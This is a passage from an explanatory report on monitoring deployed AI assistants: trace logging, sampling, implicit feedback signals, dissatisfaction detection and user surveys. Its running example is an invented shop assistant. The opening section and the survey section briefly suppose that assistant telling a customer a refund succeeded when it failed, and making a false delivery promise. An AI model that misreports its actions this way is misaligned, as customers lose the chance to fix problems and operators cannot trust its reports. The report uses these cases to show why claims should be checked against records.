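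A single "outcome" field could store either the assistant's claim or the ledger result, but not both. If it stored the claim, the failed refund would count as a success. If the ledger check later replaced the claim, the shop would know that the refund had failed but not that the assistant had told the customer otherwise. The record would then look the same as one where the assistant truthfully replied "your card has expired, please give us another", which also leaves no payment in the ledger but lets the customer do something about it.

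The checked outcome also needs a value for "not checked yet". Suppose the assistant claims to have issued 5,000 refunds in a week, of which the ledger confirms 4,000 and contradicts 100, while 900 have not been checked. The failure rate among checked refunds is 100 in 4,100, or 2.4%. If the software counted blanks as successes, the rate would be 2.0%, and it would drop further as the backlog of unchecked refunds grew.

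### Common names for the fields

The shop can take some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for recording what software does, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read the records. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one timed operation a span. Each model call and tool call in the refund trace would be a span, linked to the span that triggered it.

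OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out names and meanings for the fields of an agent's spans. In the spring 2026 edition, the fields for a call to an agent had these levels of requirement:

| Level | Fields, among others |
|---|---|
| Always required | Type of operation, provider of the model |
| Required under a condition | Error type if the operation failed; conversation identifier, agent version and requested model if available |
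| Recommended | Model served, temperature, counts of input and output text, reason the model stopped |
| Only if the operator opts in | Messages, instructions to the model, definitions of the tools |

OpenTelemetry's conventions separate the requested model from the served one because the two can differ. In its example, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the served model is "gpt-4-0613". The recorded provider may also differ from the actual one, because several companies offer their models through an interface that OpenAI designed.

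The list covers the middle of the refund trace well but the beginning and end poorly. It has no fields for recording when a customer regenerates, edits, copies or undoes something, and none for the shop's task labels. It also has no separate version number for the instructions, although the shop could raise the agent version whenever it edits them. For the outcome, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes a standard event that holds an evaluator's score and explanation. The shop could use this event to store the result of the ledger check, but OpenTelemetry doesn't run the check.

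The names in OpenTelemetry's conventions are also not final. Wang, writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still marked "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, confirms the move. An operator that adopts the conventions now saves much translation work but should record which version it follows.

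Software advertised as following the conventions may follow them only in part. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) reviewed the libraries that produce these records. Groves is an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, and his ranking of the products is opinion, but his examples are specific. One library used the right names but sent every number as text, so a receiving system had to convert the values before adding them up. Others renamed the standard fields or attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. He advises operators to look at the raw records before they trust a claim of compatibility.

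### How much to keep and where to record it

OpenTelemetry omits message text by default because it is likely to contain personal information. The shop has three broad options for handling this text, which differ in the questions the shop can answer later.

If the shop logs only metadata, such as times, versions and tool calls, it can find slow servers and failed lookups. It can't find the kettle that was promised but never sent, because the promise exists only in the text. Alternatively, a program can label each response when the assistant sends it, for example as "promised a replacement", and discard the words. The shop can then compare promises with orders every day. But if reviewers later notice that the assistant is helping customers to invent damage, they can't count the earlier cases, because no label for them existed. Keeping the full text makes that possible, but it intrudes most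 on customers' privacy. Rao and colleagues note that the developers of Anthropic's Clio describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The shop could probably start by keeping labels for all sessions and full text for a small share. It would still need to decide how long to keep the text and with whose consent.

The size of that share determines which faults it can reveal. A random 1% of the shop's sessions is 1,000 a week. If a fault affects 1 session in 500, that sample would contain two cases a week on average, and none in about 14% of weeks. A 10% sample would contain about 20 a week.

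The software should keep or drop whole sessions, never individual events. If it kept a random tenth of all events, most orders would be missing from the log. A reviewer who saw the assistant promise an order but found no record of one couldn't tell whether the assistant had failed to place it or the software had dropped the entry.

When the software decides what to keep also matters. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be present when a span begins, so that software can use them to decide whether to keep it: the type of operation, provider, requested model, and server address and port. None of them shows how the request turned out. An operator who wants to keep every session with an error must wait until the session ends, and must then correct for keeping a larger share of those sessions. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 sessions contain an error, and the shop keeps all of those plus a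 random tenth of the other 97,000. Errors then appear in 3,000 of 12,700 stored sessions, or 24%, when the true figure is 3%. Each stored session should therefore include the probability that the software would keep it. The random tenth is also needed to catch silent failures, since they raise no error.

The last choice is whether to log events on the server or on the client, which is the web page or app on the customer's device. The server handles model calls, tool calls and errors, so its log of these is more complete. But only the client can record that a customer copied a line, edited a draft before sending it, or closed the page before the answer appeared. Client events go missing when a browser blocks them or a phone loses its connection, and the device's clock may be wrong. The shop should log on both, pass the trace identifier to the page so that it can match the two sets of events,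 and not assume from a missing client event that the customer did nothing. Standard tools for client logging are recent. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports the first official release of OpenTelemetry's browser software in May 2026.

### How logs go wrong

A log can be faulty without producing any error, and the numbers drawn from it may still look plausible.

If the software doesn't record which version of the instructions produced each answer, an engineer can't compare answers from before and after an edit. Dates don't reliably identify the version, because companies often release a change to a few servers first, and two versions then run at the same time.

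**Renamed events.** If software version 3.5 renames "response regenerated" to "answer retried", a chart that counts the old name falls to zero on release day, which looks like a great improvement. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes between editions of the OpenTelemetry conventions, including a new name in version 1.37 for the field that holds the model's provider. OpenTelemetry said that existing tools should keep sending the old edition unless the operator switched, so both names can arrive at once. Groves warns that mismatched names produce zeros on dashboards with no error message.

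Informal names cause more problems than formal ones because nobody is responsible for them. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from the open-source website project Drupal, describes tags that link related requests through undocumented prefixes. One change introduced a new prefix that no existing tool read. The proposal recommends using OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier instead.

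An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The shop can tell which by running an hourly scripted test session that triggers each type of event. If the test's "regenerate" event doesn't arrive, the logging has failed. The test sessions need a label so that nobody counts them as customer sessions.

Counting retries as new requests can distort the failure rate. In the refund trace, the tool attempted one refund twice. Suppose five of 100 refund requests time out once and then succeed. A count of attempts gives five failures in 105, or 4.8%, although every customer's request went through. The shared key and the separate step for each attempt prevent this, and the key also lets the refund tool detect a repeat and avoid paying twice. Add-on libraries can also inflate counts. Groves found that they sometimes record a span that the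 main program has already recorded.

**Sessions split across devices.** A customer asks about a refund on her phone, loses signal and finishes on a laptop. The log shows two sessions, one of them apparently abandoned. If she signed in on both devices, the pseudonymous identifier and the order number can link them. The shop should store that link in an extra field without changing the original sessions, because some links will be wrong, for example when a couple shares an account. A session can also split on a single device. The monitoring company Honeycomb groups spans by conversation identifier and tells its customers to put one on every span, but under OpenTelemetry's conventions, automatic tools should fill it in only when it is readily available. A shop that manages its own conversation history may have to add the identifier itself.

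### Use that the log cannot cover

Everything so far applies when the operator owns the software around the model. Often one company (the developer) trains the model and another (the deployer) builds it into a product, and each holds part of the trace. The vendor of the shop's model handles steps 2, 4 and 8. It can log that the model requested a refund, but it can't see the ledger, so it can't find out that the customer never got her money. The shop has the ledger but can't tell what the vendor changed between two versions of the model.

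Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of an index of developers' transparency, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer gathers that information and passes it on. Activity logs may contain personal data that deployers cannot legally share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers can also prevent sharing. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends include the vendor's identifier for each response. A deployer that stores this identifier can quote it when reporting a bad answer, and a vendor that has kept its own record can look up the call without receiving the customer's conversation again.

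The shop can log even less if customers reach the assistant through another company's messaging app. It receives their messages but can't tell when they copy or edit text or close the page. One workshop participant said "we just don't have visibility" into what such outside applications do with an organisation's data.

Some AI use never appears in the log. Rao and colleagues report that employees with an approved AI tool may still use a personal account for certain questions. If the shop's staff start using its internal assistant less, they may have fewer questions, or they may have found a chatbot they prefer. The log is the same in both cases, so the shop will have to ask them.

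## Reading user behaviour as a sign of failure

Most customers never tell the shop what they thought of an answer, but they do react to it by asking again in different words, pressing stop, or leaving. Implicit feedback is a judgement that an operator infers from such reactions, whereas explicit feedback, such as a rating, is given by the user on purpose. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from customers, and nearly every session contains some, but each reaction has several possible causes, and only some of them are failures.

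### Eight signals

The table lists the main signals as they would appear in the invented support assistant, each with a check that can show whether the cause is a failure or something harmless.

| Signal | Failure it suggests | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The assistant misunderstood the request | The customer is adding a detail or a second request | Do both messages ask for the same action on the same order? |
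| Correction | The assistant got a fact wrong or ignored an instruction | The customer has had a change of mind, or is mistaken | Compare the disputed statement with the earlier messages and the policy text |
| Regeneration | The first answer was wrong or unclear | The customer wants several versions to choose from | Do the two answers contradict each other? |
| Interruption | The assistant was doing the wrong thing or taking too long | The customer had already read enough | What did the customer do next, and how long had the assistant been running? |
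| Undoing an edit | The assistant changed the wrong thing | The customer's plans changed | Did the customer soon make a different version of the same change? |
| Abandonment | The customer gave up | The customer had what they came for | Look for the finished action in the order record, and for later contact by phone or email |
| Escalation to a person | The assistant couldn't solve the problem | Shop policy requires a person, or the customer prefers one | Did the member of staff do anything the assistant was allowed to do? |
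| Return with the same problem | The first solution didn't work | The customer wants a progress report, or a second item has broken | Match the order and item, then see whether the first solution went through |

It is hard to tell why a user regenerated an answer without knowing the task. A customer who regenerates a gift message probably wants other versions to choose from, while one who regenerates "your refund was paid on Tuesday" may doubt it. If the new answer gives Wednesday, the operator knows that at least one of the two is wrong, whatever the customer's motive.

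Escalation is sometimes the correct result. If the shop requires staff to approve every refund above £200, a perfect assistant would hand over all of those cases. The number of escalations also depends on how easily customers can find the button. If the shop moves it to a submenu, escalations will fall even if the answers are no better.

### Why a short session can mean success or surrender

A fall in average session length could be good or bad, because users leave both when they have their answer and when they give up. Suppose two customers each send the assistant one message and leave within a minute. One asks how long she has to return a kettle, reads "30 days" and needs nothing else. The other asks why his refund is late, reads that refunds take up to ten working days, and gives up, then phones the shop the next day. Both logs show one turn, no error and no further action.

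Knowing the task resolves some of these cases. The assistant asks customers to confirm their address before it orders a replacement, so a replacement needs at least two turns. If 600 replacement sessions in a week end after one turn, none of them can have produced an order. A question about the return period, however, should ideally take only one turn. To interpret the late refund session, the shop has to link it to the phone call.

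Abandonment also depends on who the user is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The rating came from the same transcript, so some people may have looked like novices because the session was going badly. Still, if a sale brings the shop many first-time customers, abandonment could rise without any change in the assistant.

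Abandoned sessions can also be missing from the data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. If a developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, the logging tool did not publish the session. The captured sessions had a mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the mean would be 58.6. The shop would have the same problem if its software saved a session only when the customer closed the chat window properly.

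### What users write next

A reader can usually learn more about an answer from the user's next message than from a click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these messages in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat is the set of ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof also used. The LMSYS conversations come from a website where people compare language models, so the users were often testing the models.

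The researchers labelled every user message after the first, using six categories from earlier work. A message could contain no feedback or positive feedback ("Great job!"). The other four categories were kinds of negative feedback, in which the user

- rephrases the request;
- points out that the answer was wrong, without explaining how to fix it;
- points out that the answer was wrong and explains how to fix it;
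- asks for information that the answer left out.

Feedback turned out to be very common, and most of it was negative.

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

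These percentages are much too high to use as failure rates. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already marked feedback. The definition of feedback is also broad, since one of the paper's examples of implicit feedback is a request to label the y-axis of a plot. The first plot may have been faulty, or the user may have thought of an improvement after seeing it. Satisfied users also tend to stop writing, so in most conversations that reach a fifth message, the user still needed something.

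Automatic detection worked poorly. Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label each message. Of the messages it marked as feedback, 61.1% were feedback according to the human labels, and it found only 35.9% of all the feedback. About 83% of the messages in the table contain feedback, so marking every message as feedback would have done better on both measures. A current model would probably do better, but an operator should test it on whole conversations, because GPT-4o-mini had found 69.2% of the feedback in short excerpts that always ended in feedback.

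Praise can be misleading as well. In both collections, the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. An operator who measured success by praise would count these answers as successes.

The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took answers that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of replacement, one based only on the original request and the other also based on the old answer and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7B, on each kind of replacement and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for the purpose, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

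Two models and two collections gave four comparisons. Including the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three and made almost no difference in the fourth, but it lowered the WildBench score in all four. For Vicuna trained on WildChat, for example, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.38 to 6.86, while the WildBench score fell from 27.97 to 23.38.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Training on answers to complaints may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Or it may teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which helps when a request is vague but does harm when the instructions are clear and complete. The second possibility also matters for monitoring. If a customer replies "shorter" to an explanation of the refund rules, the shop learns what that customer wanted, but if it then shortens the explanation for everyone, the next customer may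 miss a condition that applies to her.

### Dissatisfaction reported by the users themselves

In Liu and colleagues' study, researchers decided which messages contained feedback. But a user can be dissatisfied without showing it, and a message that reads like a complaint may come from a satisfied user. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the ChatGPT Dissatisfaction Dataset (Kim and colleagues, 2024), in which users marked the responses that had dissatisfied them.

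Saito and colleagues used the English part, which has 107 dialogues with 824 user messages. They labelled a message "dissatisfied" if it came directly after a response the user had marked. This applied to 147 messages, or 17.8%. They asked whether a program could pick out those messages from the text.

Each program scored every message, which ranked the messages from most to least likely to show dissatisfaction. The researchers measured the quality of this ranking with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged messages that do show dissatisfaction, and recall is the share of all messages showing dissatisfaction that the program flagged. As a reviewer works down the list, recall rises and precision usually falls. AUPRC is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall.

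Suppose a program ranks ten messages, two of them dissatisfied, and puts those two first and fourth. Precision is 100% at the first dissatisfied message (one out of one) and 50% at the second (two out of four), so the average precision is 75%. If a program put a long list in random order, any stretch of it would contain about the same share of dissatisfied messages as the whole list. The chance level here is therefore 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied messages in the whole list.

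The table shows the AUPRC of three of the methods, averaged over five random splits of the data into training and test sets. The researchers trained BERT-small, a small language model, on part of the data, and gave GPT-5.1, a much larger model, only two examples. The local outlier factor measures how unusual a text is compared with the others.

| Method | ChatGPT's response only | User's message only | Response and message | User's previous and current messages |
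|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |
| Random order | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

The best result, about 33%, is clearly above chance, but about two out of three flagged messages would be false alarms at an average point in the list. The result is also harder to interpret because BERT-small scored 32.0% from ChatGPT's response alone (first column), without seeing how the user reacted. It may have learned which kinds of response tend to displease people. It may also have recognised particular conversations, since messages from one dialogue could be in both the training and the test set.

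Including the user's previous message made a large difference to the local outlier factor, an outlier detection method. In one dialogue, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". That word means little alone, but it stands out after a full request. Other dissatisfied users hardly changed their wording. One asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", and marked the response in between as dissatisfying. The outlier method missed this case, but a classifier caught it.

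In a smaller set that Saito and colleagues collected, a Japanese user told ChatGPT that it was wrong and repeated what they were looking for, but had not marked the response as dissatisfying. Most reviewers would probably have called this message a clear complaint.

The dataset is too small to support firm conclusions. Each test set contains 30% of the messages, so every score depends on only about 44 dissatisfied messages. The dialogues come from 2024 or earlier, and people used to better models may complain about different things. The advantage of including the previous message disappeared in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, though those sets had only 20, 6 and 26 dialogues. The dialogues were also open-ended, so it is unclear how well the result would apply to a shop's customers.

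### Interruptions, approvals and corrections in coding agents

Users of coding agents leave more traces than users of chat assistants. They can stop the agent in the middle of a task, approve or refuse its actions, and delete the code it has written.

Interruptions become more common as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users do so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let the agent run without approving individual actions also rises, from roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so beginners can refuse a bad step in advance and have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary.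 They may also give it harder tasks, which would need more intervention.

An operator who ignores users' experience levels can mistake a change in the mix of users for a change in the agent. Suppose beginners interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users interrupt 9%. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the overall interruption rate is 7%. If experienced users later account for three quarters of turns, the rate rises to 8%, although neither group has changed its behaviour. Approvals are also an unreliable sign of satisfaction, because beginners have to give them to get any work done and experienced users may have switched them off.

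The reasons for interrupting also vary. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19% did not suggest a failure, because the user had received enough help (7%), the user wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or the requirements had changed (5%).

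Baumann and colleagues found that users are especially likely to interrupt an agent when it finishes planning and starts work. This step makes up 0.1% of the agent's tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. An interruption there may mean that the plan was bad, but if so, the user caught the problem before the agent had changed any code.

Users also object after the agent has finished a turn. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code users interrupted or pushed back in 50.2% of turns, yet an automated grader rated 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. This is partly because "pushback" included changes of mind. The labelling model's instructions gave "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction.

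A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the same collection. They counted a breakdown between developer and agent only if the developer had objected, and they treated a series of objections to one problem as a single episode. In command-line sessions, they found 0.051 episodes per turn, about a ninth of the pushback rate that Baumann and colleagues report. The two sets of sessions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. A pushback rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator states what it counts.

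Even with the strict definition, the model searching the transcripts initially flagged 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected 46% of them. In many of the rejected cases, the model had flagged an action by the agent that the developer had accepted. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

Developers can also show that they reject an agent's code by deleting it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved project. In a sample of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted passages didn't reappear in any form, so the developers had apparently not just moved them. But keeping code doesn't show that it is good. When the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% when human and agent wrote it together. Yet a scanning program found about three times as many new security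 weaknesses per line when the agent wrote nearly all of the code. Developers may have kept more of the agent's code in these cases because they read less of it.

Problems often continue into the next session. In Tang and colleagues' data, breakdowns occurred in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with a breakdown, compared with 33.6% of sessions that followed one without. The agent may be repeating its mistakes, but consecutive sessions in one project also share the same difficult code and often, presumably, the same demanding developer. The evidence for repeated mistakes is stronger when the same type of problem returns. Among pairs of consecutive sessions that both had breakdowns, faulty commands followed faulty commands about four times as often as expected by chance.

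Sessions that run into trouble don't always fail. In Anthropic's study of expertise, at least 80% of the troubled sessions with intermediate or better users still ended in at least partial success, as did 60% of those with novices. Only 9.3% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied showed how the problem ended, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm that something now works. An operator who counts complaints will therefore include many problems that the user and the agent went on to solve.

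### How much to trust each signal

A signal is strong if failures are much more common in sessions that contain it than in sessions overall. The shop can measure this by checking a random sample of sessions against the order records and the policy text. Suppose it checks 1,000 sessions and finds that 100 failed, or 10% (these figures are invented). Customers corrected a fact in 40 sessions, and 28 of those failed, or 70%, so a factual correction is a strong signal. Another 400 sessions ended after one turn, and 48 of those failed. That is 12%, close to the overall rate, so a short session by itself is very weak evidence of failure.

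The sample also shows how many failures a signal misses. In this example, customers corrected only 28 of the 100 failures, and those who believed a wrong answer had no reason to correct it.

The strongest signs of failure are probably those the shop can check against another record. For example, a customer might correct a checkable fact, come back about an order whose first solution never went through, or cancel a change and soon make it differently. A reviewer can use the behaviour to find the likely failure and the record to confirm it.

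Rephrasing, regeneration, interruption and escalation mean different things in different tasks. In Baumann and colleagues' data, developers pushed back against 74% of messages in a group about the visual design of software, where people often have to see a version before they know what they want. The same rate would be alarming among customers asking for refunds. The shop should compare these signals only within one kind of task and, where it can, among users with similar experience.

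Session length, silence, approval and changes in writing style are weak evidence of failure on their own, but they can help a reviewer decide which sessions to look at first. If a customer asks about a late refund and leaves after one message, that session deserves attention before one in which a customer asked about the return period and left just as quickly.

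## Asking users while they use the system

The shop could ask a customer who left after one message whether she got what she needed. An in-situ survey does this while she can still see the system's answer. Davis and colleagues, who designed Microsoft's playtest surveys, objected to surveys that ask people about games they played some time ago. One respondent may have finished the game and another may have quit early, so their ratings describe different experiences, and memories of past experiences are biased in well-documented ways. In the playtests, everyone used the same equipment, typically for about an hour, and answered straight afterwards.

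The operator of a support assistant has much less control over what people experience, but it can decide when to ask them questions, what to ask and how often. Each choice affects who replies and what the replies mean.

### When to ask

| Trigger | Example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | After one answer in ten, whatever happened | Estimating how customers in general feel | Few replies about rare problems |
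| After an event | After a customer regenerates an answer | Finding out why the event happened | No information about sessions without the event |
| At the end | When the customer ends the chat | Getting a judgement of the whole session | Misses customers who leave abruptly |

An end-of-session question can seriously underestimate dissatisfaction because it misses customers who leave early. Suppose 20,000 of the shop's 100,000 weekly customers close the page before the question appears, and 10,000 of them are dissatisfied (these figures are again invented, and each customer has one session). Of the 80,000 who stay, another 10,000 are dissatisfied. Then 20% of all customers are dissatisfied, but the survey would show only 12.5%, even if everyone who saw the question replied.

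The shop can use several survey triggers at once if its software records which one prompted each reply. If it also starts surveying users after failed order lookups and pools their replies with those from its random sample, dissatisfaction will appear to rise because a larger share of the surveyed sessions will contain errors.

### Wording, scale, frequency and placement

The customer with the cracked kettle answered "yes" to "Did this solve your problem?" before anyone could know whether a new kettle would come. "Was the answer clear?" would have been a fairer question at that moment. "Was the answer clear and correct?" would have been worse, because neither "yes" nor "no" would be accurate for a customer who found the answer clear but doubted it was correct.

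A two-point scale, such as thumbs up or down, takes one click but has no suitable choice for a customer whose problem is only partly solved. A five-point scale allows ratings in between, although people differ in what they mean by a four. With either scale, a question about the outcome needs a "too early to tell" option. If many customers choose that option, the shop is asking too soon.

A rating is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Davis and colleagues give the example of a basketball game in which 70% of testers like how the characters move. The designers can't tell whether to spend money on improving the movement unless they know how similar games score. Microsoft therefore asked many of the same questions in every playtest and added a few specific to each game. The shop should likewise keep its main question unchanged and store a version number for the wording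 and scale.

Limiting how often each customer is surveyed protects them from constant questions, but the results then measure the average customer's opinion rather than the quality of the average session. Suppose the shop asks each customer at most once a month. If one customer uses the assistant once that month and another uses it 20 times, each can give only one reply, although the second customer had 20 of the 21 sessions.

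Where the question appears affects who notices it. A box that covers the chat gets attention but interrupts people, while a line below the answer is easy to miss. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every answer don't interrupt anyone, but the shop can't calculate a meaningful reply rate for them because it doesn't know which customers considered pressing one.

### This answer, this task or the longer term

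| Subject | Example question | When to ask | What a favourable reply can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer | "Was this answer clear?" | Directly below the answer | The answer was clear but wrong |
| This task | "Has your kettle arrived?" | After the promised date | The customer had to phone the shop twice |
| The longer term | "How often do you check what the assistant tells you?" | Every few months | People misjudge their own habits |

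A customer could give a thumbs-up when the assistant promises that a kettle will arrive, then answer "no" a week later when asked whether it had. Both answers would be honest. Averaging them into one satisfaction score would give the shop a mediocre number and hide the fact that the assistant had made a convincing false promise.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks people how much more they get done in the same time than before, and how often they use Claude for tasks such as debugging and writing tests. A rating of one session could not show these longer-term patterns, but the survey questions are harder to answer. Respondents have to estimate how much they would have done without Claude, and someone who gets 5% more done could fairly choose either "no significant change" or "0-20% more".

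Surveys about use in general can also help when a log doesn't explain a change, such as a drop in how often the shop's staff use its internal assistant. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a feature, still in beta, that lets administrators ask colleagues who use Claude short questions. Usage figures show how much people use Claude, while the surveys are meant to find out what they do with it and what gets in their way.

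### The session question in Claude Code

Claude Code sometimes asks its users, "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, this prompt collects only the user's rating or dismissal, not the transcript or other session data.

Users may then see a separate request to let Anthropic look at the transcript. They can agree, refuse, or refuse and stop the request from appearing again. If they agree, the software uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents and the raw session log. It first removes access keys that match known patterns but leaves source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and says it won't use them or the survey replies to train its models.

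The two-step design makes it easy for users to give a rating without giving up any privacy. But an engineer can't tell what went wrong from a bad rating unless the user also shares the session. Developers who work on confidential code will probably share less often, so faults specific to their work may be missing from the transcripts.

Users can change how often the question appears by setting a probability between 0 and 1, or turn it off. The software vendor Agnost AI reports that the survey appears in 0.5% of sessions and offers "bad", "fine" and "good", though Anthropic's documentation does not confirm this. At that rate, the shop would ask 500 customers a week. If 4% replied, it would get 20 replies, and if 40% of those were dissatisfied, the true share among customers who reply could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

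Some users never see the survey. *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, describes the survey as popping up "mid-flow" and gives the setting that removes it. Turning off Claude Code's usage reporting also removes the survey. If experienced users know these settings better than beginners do, the survey will under-represent experienced users.

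Users cannot see the combined results either. Benenson (2026), in *Introducing: Code Canary*, complains that a developer having a bad day with Claude can't tell whether the model has become worse or the task is harder. With Code Canary, Benenson is trying to collect ratings of coding agents independently of the companies that make them. It will probably attract people who already suspect a decline, so it has its own selection problem.

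### When most people do not reply

Suppose the shop asks 10,000 customers whether they were satisfied, and 2,000 (20%) were not. Dissatisfied customers have more reason to reply, so 8% of them do, compared with 3% of the others. A month later, the shop moves the question further down the page. Dissatisfied customers still look for it, but the reply rate among the others falls to 2%.

| | First month | Second month |
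|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied customers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Their replies | 160 (8%) | 160 (8%) |
| Other customers | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Their replies | 240 (3%) | 160 (2%) |
| All replies | 400 | 320 |
| Dissatisfied share of replies | 40% | 50% |

The survey overstates dissatisfaction by a factor of two in the first month and shows it getting worse in the second, although nothing about the assistant has changed. This distortion is called non-response bias. Its size depends on the ratio between the two reply rates:

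odds of dissatisfaction among replies = true odds × (reply rate of dissatisfied customers ÷ reply rate of others)

The odds here are the number of dissatisfied customers divided by the number of other customers. The true odds are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. In the first month, dissatisfied customers reply at 8/3 the rate of the others, which raises the odds among replies to 0.67 and the dissatisfied share to 40%. In the second month, they reply at four times the rate of the others, so the odds are 1 and the share is 50%. If both groups had replied at the same rate, even a very low one, the survey would have been right on average.

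The shop can see that its overall reply rate fell from 4% to 3.2%, which is a useful warning. But it can't correct for the change, because it doesn't know how many of the silent customers were dissatisfied. Non-response can also hide a real decline in satisfaction. If dissatisfaction rose to 30% while the reply rate of dissatisfied customers fell to about 4.7%, the shop would get 140 replies from dissatisfied customers out of 350, which is still 40%.

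Asking more people doesn't help much. Increasing the number of replies from 400 to 4,000 would reduce the usual margin of error from about 5 percentage points to 1.5, but the result would still centre on 40%, so the shop would be more confident in a wrong number.

Random prompting removes one source of bias, because the shop rather than the customer chooses who gets the question. Customers can still ignore it, but the shop has a list of everyone it asked, so it can compare those who replied with those who didn't by task, language and software version.

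The shop can use that comparison to correct the result by weighting the replies. Suppose half of the 10,000 customers asked about refunds, with 30% dissatisfied, and half asked about the status of an order, with 10% dissatisfied. Suppose also that 6% of the refund customers and 2% of the others reply, and that within each group satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to reply. The shop then gets 300 replies about refunds and 100 about orders, and 25% of all replies are from dissatisfied customers. If the shop gives each task half the weight, it gets the correct figure of 20%.

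That works because satisfied and dissatisfied customers with the same task are equally likely to reply. In the original example, dissatisfied customers are more likely to reply. If 8% of them and 3% of others reply within each task, the survey shows 53% dissatisfied for refunds and 23% for orders. Weighting the tasks equally gives 38%, hardly better than the raw 40%. The software can only weight by properties it has logged, and here the chance of replying depends on the opinion the shop is trying to measure.

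A more expensive remedy is to contact a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose the shop phones 200 of the 9,600 customers who didn't reply, reaches 180 and finds that 35 of them, or 19%, are dissatisfied. Applying that share to all 9,600 and adding the 160 dissatisfied replies gives an estimate of about 20% overall. The margin of error is nearly 6 points either way, and by the time of the call customers may have forgotten their experience or discovered that their refund never came. Even so, 180 answers from people who didn't reply at first are more useful here than several thousand extra clicks.

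### What people expect to dislike

A survey that asks people to predict their feelings can mislead even if everyone replies. According to Hopson's account in Polygon, researchers made this mistake when they studied *Halo 2*'s matchmaking, which players loved after release.

When the study took place in 2003, players usually found online opponents through lobbies. They read a list of lobby descriptions, joined one and left if they didn't like the other players. Whoever created the lobby chose the maps and could remove people. In Bungie's design, players would choose only a general type of match, and the system would pick the map, the rules and the opponents.

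Hopson and Pagulayan showed players written descriptions, paper prototypes and sketches of the screens. They originally wanted to know whether players would understand the system, and the players clearly did. But almost all of the players also said they hated it. The researchers reported this to Bungie as a fact about how players would feel after release.

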